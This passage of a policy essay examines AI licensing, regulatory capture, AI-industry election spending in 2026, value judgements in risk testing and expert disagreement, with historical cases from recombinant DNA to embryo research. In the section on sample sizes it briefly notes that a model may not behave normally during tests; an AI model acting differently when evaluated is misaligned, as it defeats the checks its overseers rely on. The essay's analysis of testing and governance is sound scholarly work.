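By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had made this argument part of a broader view of AI as a "normal" technology that spreads slowly through society. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience, meaning preparation that limits the damage when something goes wrong. They support transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and several competing regulators. They also argue that a government shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which is close to Estlund's objection to rule by the wise. They admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder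 to control if one ever appeared.

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor softened their position on testing but not on licences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they treat voluntary tests before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They are more suspicious of measures that act on predicted harms, restrict people who haven't caused them, or bypass normal lawmaking. The ban on foreign users of Fable 5, a month later, did all three. They now think restricting access gains only a few months, because openly available models follow so closely behind the best ones.

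A few months would be enough to fix many software bugs, but not to replace the cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found to be weak in December. This supports preparing early. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government is bad at the patient lawmaking that resilience requires, so their preferred policy may not be adopted either.

The United States has since moved some way towards licensing without passing a licensing law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Sen (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that within weeks officials had used this nominally voluntary system to shape the release of two leading models. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory vetting, as with cars and medicines. Sexton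 says the government's testing centre has a budget of only 15 million dollars, too little to assess models systematically. A centre with so little money would have to rely heavily on the companies' own experts, which gives anyone worried about capture a reason to want it better funded.

### If there is no regulator, company executives decide

Howard's licensing board would be unelected, but so are the executives who would otherwise make its decisions. Companies can already restrict access to AI without a licensing law, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it chose who could use Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, fears that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier.

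If AI is left unregulated, company executives make the decisions, and they answer mainly to their companies' owners. A regulatory board is more accountable because legislators can rewrite its rules or abolish it, and courts can review its decisions. This is a strong reply to the claim that leaving AI alone keeps experts out of power, but it doesn't show that any particular board would be better than none. If the companies captured the board, the same executives would be making the decisions with the government's authority behind them.

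Supporters of open source have another answer: publish the models so that no executive controls access. a16z, an investment firm that stands to profit from lighter regulation, says in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that open source "combats market concentration". But someone has to pay to train each model, and whoever pays decides whether to publish the next one. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall every copy.

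### Technology companies and populists

The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that large technology companies and populist politicians both gain from weak public oversight. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), he writes that populist leaders portray regulators and independent courts as obstacles to decisive action, while the companies can see them as obstacles to rapid growth. When politicians weaken an agency on those grounds, they also help companies that want it weakened so they can grow faster. The companies also take on "quasi-governance roles" as more public services depend on AI.

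Fortunato describes shared incentives but doesn't show that the two groups work together. The two groups can also come into conflict. The Trump administration restricted Fable 5, and in November 2026 American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

There is little evidence that AI companies themselves attack regulation in anti-elite language. The clearest example comes from the commentator Norman Lewis, who in 2023 blamed a "safety-obsessed, technocratic elite" for AI rules (Lewis, in *The public has been shut out of the AI debate*), but he wasn't speaking for a company. Sacks came close in August 2026 when he said AI was "too powerful to centralize", though he is an investor and former official. In Kansas, the AI-focused political group Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement warning that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would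 regulate AI "for their benefit". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts AI spending in the Kansas race at just $81,000.

The industry usually argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

### Political spending in the 2026 midterms

The evidence of political spending is much better. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's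 president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's Republican pick for the Senate lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". By October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that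 AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

These results suggest that money can't easily buy an election once voters care about the issue. They are weaker evidence against Stigler, whose theory works best for issues that few people follow. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where it could hardly change the result. White thinks technology groups support likely winners partly to buy or reward their loyalty, which would matter later, when Congress writes the details of a law.

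The spending also complicates the claim that big AI companies want regulation to crush small ones. OpenAI had proposed licences for the most powerful models by 2023, yet its president later became one of the main donors to a campaign for light regulation. Companies can capture policy by adding rules, but they can also do it by weakening them, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls "corrosive capture" and which critics will miss if they look only for licences.

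### Whether the state is the remedy

Critics on the democratic left also fear concentrated power. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that the greatest risks come from the people who control technology. Lazar wrote it with two opponents of licensing, and later that year he and Alondra Nelson called for a broader approach to AI safety.

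The disagreement is about what government should do. Free-market critics think a stronger regulator is more valuable for companies to capture, so they want fewer rules and more competitors. Left-liberals want government to break up private power or supervise it. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud-computing market and are giving some AI developers preferential access. He proposes rules against such discrimination and, if necessary, breaking up the companies. Narayanan doesn't fit entirely into either camp. In his slides for a World Bank conference, he says to worry about "unchecked capitalism", but also warns that many defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power together.

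Ali compares the cloud companies to the railways that once carried most American coal and whose prices the states and Congress eventually regulated. Both sides can use this example. The federal commission that Congress set up to restrain the railways later protected them, and from 1935 established truckers too, by limiting competition from new trucking companies. Elected politicians were able to undo this capture, but only after 45 years, when Congress removed most of the protection in 1980 over the truckers' objections.

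## Which parts of a decision about AI risk are technical and which are political

Supporters of expert rule, their democratic critics and most opponents of licensing can agree that specialists should test AI models. They disagree about who should decide what to do with the results. In one popular compromise, experts settle the facts and politicians supply the values, much as in the decisionistic model that Habermas described.

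### A threshold for releasing a model

In a hypothetical case, a regulator must release or withhold a new model that may be dangerous. If it releases a dangerous model, society suffers a loss, L. If it withholds a safe one, society misses a benefit, B, such as faster medical research. Specialists estimate p, the chance that the model is dangerous.

Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × L, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Withholding is better when the first cost is larger than the second, which happens when

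p > B / (B + L).

Suppose B is $1 billion and L is $99 billion, so the threshold is 1 per cent. If the specialists put p at 0.5 per cent, releasing the model costs $495 million on average and withholding it costs $995 million, so the regulator should release it. Now suppose L is $999 billion, which lowers the threshold to 0.1 per cent. If the specialists still put p at 0.5 per cent, releasing the model costs about $5 billion on average and withholding it still costs $995 million, so the regulator should withhold it.

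Experts can also help estimate the loss (L) and the benefit (B). An epidemiologist can estimate how many people an engineered virus would kill, and an economist can estimate how much sooner a new drug might arrive. But no measurement can establish how many deaths from the virus would outweigh getting the drug a year earlier. Weighing L against B is therefore a political judgement, and specialists have no better claim to make it than anyone else who would live with the result.

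The formula can also reveal a judgement that somebody has already made. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Anyone who uses the formula and would accept that chance from AI must think the catastrophe at most nine times as bad as going without the benefits. An AI executive might fairly answer that a rival would build the same system anyway, because L should include only the harm that withholding the model would prevent.

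### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

The compromise assumes that experts can estimate p without making value judgements of their own. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the risk of such mistakes "inductive risk", as Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*.

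By this argument, a tester who reports that a model is "safe" has already decided how much risk of being wrong is acceptable. The tester may have accepted a 1 per cent risk when the minister who reads the report would have accepted only 0.1 per cent.

Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions that need different standards of acceptance. A batch of vaccine, for example, may be safe enough for animals but not for children. This is good advice for AI testers. If they report a 0.5 per cent probability of harm, cautious and bold governments can each decide whether that is acceptable, whereas testers who report only that a system is "safe" have already made that decision for them.

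Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who settles on a probability is still accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is correct. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that someone may be 70 per cent confident of rain without holding any further belief about that figure.

The philosopher Heather Douglas applied the argument to the work scientists do before they have a probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) uses studies of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. In one study, researchers gave dioxin to rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Other experts later counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides, because some were hard to classify. Counting every borderline slide as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them all as harmless may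 leave people exposed. The pathologist's choice therefore affects the data used to calculate p. Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they choose methods, describe data and interpret results.

As Elliott (2011) explains, she allows scientists' values to affect how much evidence they demand, but not to act as "reasons in themselves to accept a claim". A tester who dislikes AI companies can't treat that dislike as evidence against a model, but may demand stronger evidence before clearing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

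Jeffrey's approach can handle some of this. The pathologist could report how many slides were borderline and calculate the risk both ways. However, a large assessment involves hundreds of such choices, many of which nobody notices, and no one can run every study in every possible way. Douglas is right that values affect p, but they don't make it arbitrary, because nobody could make a deadly poison look harmless just by reclassifying a few slides.

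### Value judgements in AI testing

Testers first have to choose which harms to look for. If they check whether a model can help with cyberattacks but not whether lonely users become dependent on it, officials will have an estimate of only the first danger. They may then treat the second as if it didn't exist.

Testers also have to define the harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons. A "catastrophic" outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome if governments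 and organisations took no further measures against AI risks.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) also uses $100 billion in its definition of a major harm, but pairs it with 50 deaths. Taken literally, the first definition would value a life at $100,000 and the second at $2 billion, though neither team meant to put a price on life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of their definition may not be equivalent and that small changes could move a risk across the 10 per cent threshold.

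Then someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in 100 attempts. If the true rate were one in 100, a tester would see 300 harmless answers in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so 300 harmless answers rule out that rate with the customary 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model behaves normally during tests, which it may not. It also doesn't determine which rate to tolerate or whether a 5 per cent chance of error is acceptable.

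If the tests are inconclusive, whether a developer can release a model depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer who must prove that the model is safe cannot release it, but if the regulator must prove that it is dangerous, the developer can. *Practical Values and Uncertainty* makes a similar point about regulation in general, arguing that regulators have to decide whether too much or too little regulation is more acceptable.

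The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Suppose again that L is 99 times B, so the threshold for society is 1 per cent. If the developer receives all the benefit but would bear only a tenth of the loss, its own threshold is about 9 per cent. On average, it would gain from releasing a model with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, while everyone else would lose. The developer's engineers could estimate p perfectly and still recommend the wrong decision for the public.

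The experts in the Delphi study saw a similar mismatch. They typically rated users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to AI risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that aircraft passengers and manufacturers are in much the same position, but that compulsory standards and liability protect the passengers.

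### How far specialists disagree about catastrophe

Prominent researchers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy), according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The paper's survey of 111 AI experts found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that people may fail to control. Still, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

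Larger groups disagree too.

- In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).
- In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered a similar question about the period before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives a median of 25 per cent and a range from 5 to 95 per cent. Most of these people had presumably taken up the subject because they thought the risk was serious.
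- In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median chance of one by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly.

These figures measure different events, so they don't show that one group is five times as worried as another. The wide range within each group is harder to dismiss. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts on all subjects came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

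The institute's two scenarios also show that p depends partly on politics, since governments can influence how fast AI develops. The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 per cent under existing practices and 12 per cent if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions. An expert who gives a single figure for p is therefore assuming something about what politicians will do.

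### What experts and the public worry about

Two sets of American surveys allow a direct comparison of experts' views with the public's. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,013 experts and 5,410 other adults conducted between August and October 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public the same questions in two surveys in 2026. It reported the earlier survey in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

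| Question | Experts | Public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% | McClain and colleagues |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | McClain and colleagues |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% | McClain and colleagues |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | McClain and colleagues |
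| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 42.0% | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 35% | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 |

Experts thought a major accident or attack much more likely than the public did, while the public worried more about AI's effects on work and human contact.

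Experts and the public disagree about jobs partly because they expect different outcomes, with 64 per cent of the public but only 39 per cent of experts expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. But 76 per cent of experts also thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. People who expect to gain from AI may give less weight to other people's losses, even when they estimate those losses correctly.

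Existential risk may also be less of a concern among AI researchers than the public debate suggests. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers around the world. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. Their top three choices from a list of harms were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three as the British public's in a 2023 survey.

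O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. The 3 per cent figure only weakly supports this, because someone who fears a small chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Another 4 per cent named aligning or controlling AI. The researchers answered in summer 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

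These differences matter most when someone draws up the list of harms to test for. A panel of extinction researchers might concentrate on weapons and loss of control, while a panel of ordinary workers might add effects on employment. Both panels could then leave the measurements to the same specialists.

### When experts disagree about p

Disagreement about p doesn't always affect the decision. If the threshold is 0.1 per cent and every expert's estimate is between 0.5 and 5 per cent, they all support withholding the model. The disagreement affects the decision when some estimates are above the threshold and others are below it.

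Suppose five experts put p at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10 per cent, and the threshold is 1 per cent. The median estimate of 0.5 per cent supports release, but the mean of about 2.5 per cent supports refusal. One technical argument for the mean is that it gives the right overall chance of danger if each expert is equally likely to be correct. But nearly four-fifths of the mean comes from the most pessimistic expert's estimate. The answers to the 2023 survey had a similar gap between median and mean, so a government that used them would also have had to choose between the two.

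There are no track records to separate good forecasters of catastrophe from bad ones, so the choice of experts can change the risk estimate as much as any new evidence. An official who consulted the people at the February 2026 summit would probably hear much higher estimates than one who consulted a random sample of AI researchers.

More testing can help. In the first version of the example, where L is $99 billion and p is 0.5 per cent, a perfect test would be worth up to $495 million, because it would remove the expected cost of releasing the model. Real tests are worth less, but may still be worth much more than they cost. The regulator could also allow a limited release with strong safeguards. If that reduced L from $999 billion to $99 billion and kept most of the benefit, the threshold would rise from 0.1 per cent to nearly 1 per cent. Experts who disagreed about p might then still agree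 on the limited release.

If experts still disagree after the tests, the government needs a rule for deciding whether to allow release. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle, that governments shouldn't restrict freedom because of beliefs reasonable people can reject, would favour release when disagreement about p is wide. Under a precautionary rule, a credible minority's fear of an irreversible disaster would be enough to justify delay. Testing a model can't show which rule is better. A legislature could choose one in advance, before anyone knows whose model it would delay.

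## What happened when experts governed earlier technologies

Biologists in the 1970s disagreed about the dangers of genetic engineering much as AI researchers now disagree about the risk of catastrophe. People can now check who was right about genetic engineering, and about other technologies that governments at first left largely to specialists. The experts sometimes misjudged the danger, and sometimes the public refused to go along with them even when they had judged it well.

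### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments, and they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

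Berg and his colleagues slowed their own work before it hurt anyone, which few professions have done, but they also decided which dangers to discuss. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that the Asilomar scientists concentrated on accidental escapes and set aside biological weapons and the deliberate release of engineered organisms. Nobody at the meeting represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

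In Cambridge, Massachusetts, those people soon got a say. Harvard's own committees had approved its plan to build a laboratory for the research. The Harvard Crimson's *Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab* quotes Francis Pipkin, who chaired one of the committees, as saying, "There is no evidence from which to decide." He took this as a reason to go ahead, since nothing suggested that the work was especially dangerous. The city council instead put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed. In July 1976, after two packed hearings, it voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

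The city manager, James Sullivan, then had to appoint a review board. In a City of Cambridge (1976) letter, he rejected a board of supporters and opponents because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and he doubted he could find any without "preconceived views". He instead chose nine residents, including a nun who helped run a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nurse and an urban policy researcher (Cramer, *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*). Sullivan called them laymen, although one was a specialist in infectious diseases.

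According to Cambridge Day, none of the board's members had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

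Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had demanded "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety, wanted to extend the ban by 90 days, but Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that he got 30. In February the council wrote nearly all of the board's recommendations into law, and a new citizens' committee took over monitoring the laboratories.

The halt lasted about seven months. By December 1977 the NIH was considering looser guidelines, at a meeting that drew an overflow crowd (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977, *Recombinant DNA*). It relaxed them repeatedly over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 engineered bacteria were producing insulin for patients. The local law did not drive the industry away from Cambridge, which became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

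The board is good evidence that people without scientific training can handle a technical dispute if they have months to do it and hear from experts who disagree, but weaker evidence that they'll get the answer right. Cambridge Day says the scientists who favoured the research had both the data and the more polished case. A board might find it harder to judge a polished case based on bad data. Since the residents agreed with most of the scientists, nobody learned what Harvard would have done if they had disagreed.

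### Nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had far more power than the Asilomar scientists, and the law gave it a conflict of interest. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, a 1954 act required the AEC to continue the weapons programme, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from radiation. Strict safety rules could hinder the promotion of nuclear power by making reactors slower and more expensive to build.

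A joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission, but many of the committee's members wanted nuclear power to grow, so they were poorly placed to notice when the commission put promotion ahead of safety. In the mid-1960s the commission's experts updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident. Their drafts suggested that such an accident could kill as many as 45,000 people. The commission didn't publish the update, and released the working papers only in 1973, under pressure from critics.

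By then outsiders were attacking the Atomic Energy Commission's standards on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting, and even supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate regulation from promotion. President Ford signed the law that did so on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (detailed in Wellock and Boyle, 2025). One was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote the industry.

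Separating nuclear regulation from promotion helped less than its supporters had hoped. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. A new agency with no duty to promote the industry could still employ many of the same people, with the same habits.

The critics were right about the conflict of interest, but not necessarily about nuclear power. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and coal smoke kills people every year even without accidents. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, with broad public support. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants had replaced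 much of the lost electricity. That figure depends on a model of what would have happened without the closures, but if it's even roughly right, many people were dying because of a popular decision.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the British hills. Government scientists said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June ministers banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas and said the ban would last three weeks.

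Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains why three weeks seemed more than enough. Samples of Cumbrian lamb had contained 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of caesium per kilogram, and the limit was 1,000. Lambs lose about half their caesium every 12 days, so a lamb that ate no more of it would drop below the limit in about a week and to roughly 450 after three weeks.

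The scientists' arithmetic was correct, but they had relied on studies of lowland clay, which binds caesium. The hills are mostly acid peat, where grass goes on absorbing caesium, so the lambs kept eating it. In July ministers extended the ban indefinitely, and they lifted the last restrictions only in June 2012.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed Cumbrian farmers about their dealings with the scientists. His paper *Misunderstood misunderstanding* describes an experiment in which scientists spread a mineral called bentonite on plots of hillside and fenced sheep into each plot to see whether the mineral would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the results. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

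Wynne argues that people judge scientific advice partly by how the institution giving it has behaved before. The sheep farmers he studied lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had burned for days in 1957 and the authorities had hidden how serious the fire was. When officials whose three-week estimate had been wrong blamed Chernobyl for all the contamination, some farmers suspected Sellafield. Their suspicion was reasonable, but settling it required isotope measurements rather than knowledge of sheep.

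In Wynne's study, the farmers' best claim was that they were experts too, who knew things about sheep and grazing that the scientists needed. Critics of technocracy often cite the study as a case for democracy, but the farmers' expertise is a much better reason to include them in the research than to hold a public vote on soil chemistry. Nisbet describes farmers later helping to take measurements and discussing the results. They came to trust local scientists who spoke plainly and admitted what they didn't know, but still mistrusted central government.

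### Reassurance about BSE

The same ministry was also dealing with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", which spread through cattle feed made from the remains of other animals. In 1989 a scientific working party judged the risk to people remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong. Ministers stressed the low risk much more than the warning, and repeatedly told the public that beef was safe.

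On 20 March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably infected people. Nisbet puts the eventual number of British deaths at 178.

The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) is fairer to the government than the public was. It concluded that ministers hadn't lied, because they believed the risk was remote, and that the ministry hadn't made a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. It found most of their measures sensible, but concluded that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". Some of the statements it examined said beef was safe without explaining that this depended on people following the precautions properly.

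The people who had to enforce those precautions didn't know that human lives might depend on them either, so keeping quiet to avoid a panic probably weakened the protection. Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities would have helped if ministers had passed the probabilities on.

Too much deference to experts also caused delay. The inquiry found that ministers sometimes waited for independent scientific advice when the government could have made a better decision sooner by itself.

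### The GM Nation debate

After BSE, the British government wanted to show that it would listen. From 3 June to 18 July 2003 it sponsored *GM Nation?*, a national debate about whether to allow the commercial growing of genetically modified (GM) crops. The debate's official evaluators report that about 20,000 people attended more than 600 meetings, and that the organisers collected 36,553 questionnaires (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005, *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*).

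Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, so people with strong views were more likely to take part. The official report found more than four in five against GM crops. The evaluators then commissioned a survey of 1,363 people chosen to represent the population. According to press reports collected in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, it found 36 per cent opposed, 13 per cent in favour and 39 per cent undecided. This much smaller sample gave a better picture of public opinion, because collecting more answers from volunteers does not correct for who volunteers. Even in this survey, opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) stress in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* how many people were ambivalent.

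A House of Commons committee called the debate "an opportunity missed" in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), and blamed the government for giving it too little money and time. Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until June 2003, later told The Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". He opposed GM crops and had lost his job, so he may not be the best judge of his colleagues' motives. But Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had little influence on policy. In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle. Its maker, Bayer, dropped the crop within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

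Later evidence has supported the experts' view that GM food is safe to eat. A large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no good evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to health than ordinary ones. The public had better grounds for concern about farmland wildlife. British field trials, whose results were published only after the debate had closed, found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM beet and oilseed rape than in conventional fields, though more in GM maize.

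### Does more information bring acceptance?

Many officials and scientists in these disputes assumed that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, and that better information will bring acceptance. Scholars call this the deficit model. Tests of its prediction have produced mixed results.

*GM Nation?* seemed to refute the idea that understanding GM crops makes people accept them. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reported that the more people engaged with the subject, the harder their attitudes became. Among volunteers, this could just mean that opponents read more. Anticipating this problem, the organisers recruited 77 ordinary people, who answered a questionnaire before and after spending two weeks looking into GM crops. This was a better design, but the group was small, and there was no similar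 group that skipped the two weeks.

In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more about science tended to view it slightly more favourably. The link varied more between technologies than between countries. It was only a correlation, and people who like science may learn more about it.

Some evidence on GM food supports the deficit model, which holds that people oppose a technology because they don't understand the science. In a 2019 study, Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues taught students the science behind GM food over five weeks, and the students' attitudes towards it improved. The same year, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that the strongest opponents of GM food scored lowest on tests of scientific knowledge but thought they knew the most. Evidence on climate change fits the model less well. In 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues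 found that Americans with better scientific and mathematical skills were no more worried about climate change on average, and were more divided along cultural lines.

Information helps when someone objects because of a factual mistake, and a government helps nobody by refusing to correct such mistakes for fear of seeming patronising. But the model fails when people object for other reasons, such as concern about who will own the seeds. It also assumes that officials have the facts right, but the official message, which the Cumbrian farmers heard clearly, was wrong.

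### Embryo research and the 14-day rule

The British government handled embryo research more successfully than any of these, and started earlier. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, and the technique also let scientists study human embryos in the laboratory. In 1982 ministers asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on the subject. A minister at the time later recalled that there had been "no wide public controversy" yet (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1990).

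The committee's 16 members included doctors and scientists, but also lawyers, social workers and a theologian. In 1984 most of them recommended allowing licensed research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation. The "primitive streak", the first trace of the body's axis, appears at about that point, and soon afterwards an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members opposed all research that destroyed embryos.

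Many voters agreed with the three. In February 1985 an MP presented a petition that had gathered 2 million signatures in less than two months, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985). The petition called the newly fertilised embryo "a real, living individual human being". On the same day MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have stopped the research, but the bill later ran out of parliamentary time.

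Supporters of the research therefore had to win the argument. Two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, scientists explained to MPs what they hoped to learn about infertility and inherited disease, and Parliament kept debating the subject. When the government finally introduced its own bill, it drafted two versions of the key clause, one allowing research and one banning it, and let members of both houses vote as they liked.

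The health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, opened the Commons debate in April 1990 by setting out the scientific arguments on both sides. But he called his own view on whether an early embryo deserved the law's protection "essentially a layman's judgment" (Hansard). MPs rejected the ban and approved the clause by 362 votes to 189.

Embryologists could tell Parliament when the primitive streak appears, but not how much it matters morally. Warnock's committee proposed an answer to the moral question, and elected politicians had a real chance to reject it. People who believed that life begins at conception lost the vote in 1990, but they had come close to winning in 1985 and could campaign to change the law again. A win in 1985 would have stopped work that led to the screening of embryos for serious inherited diseases.

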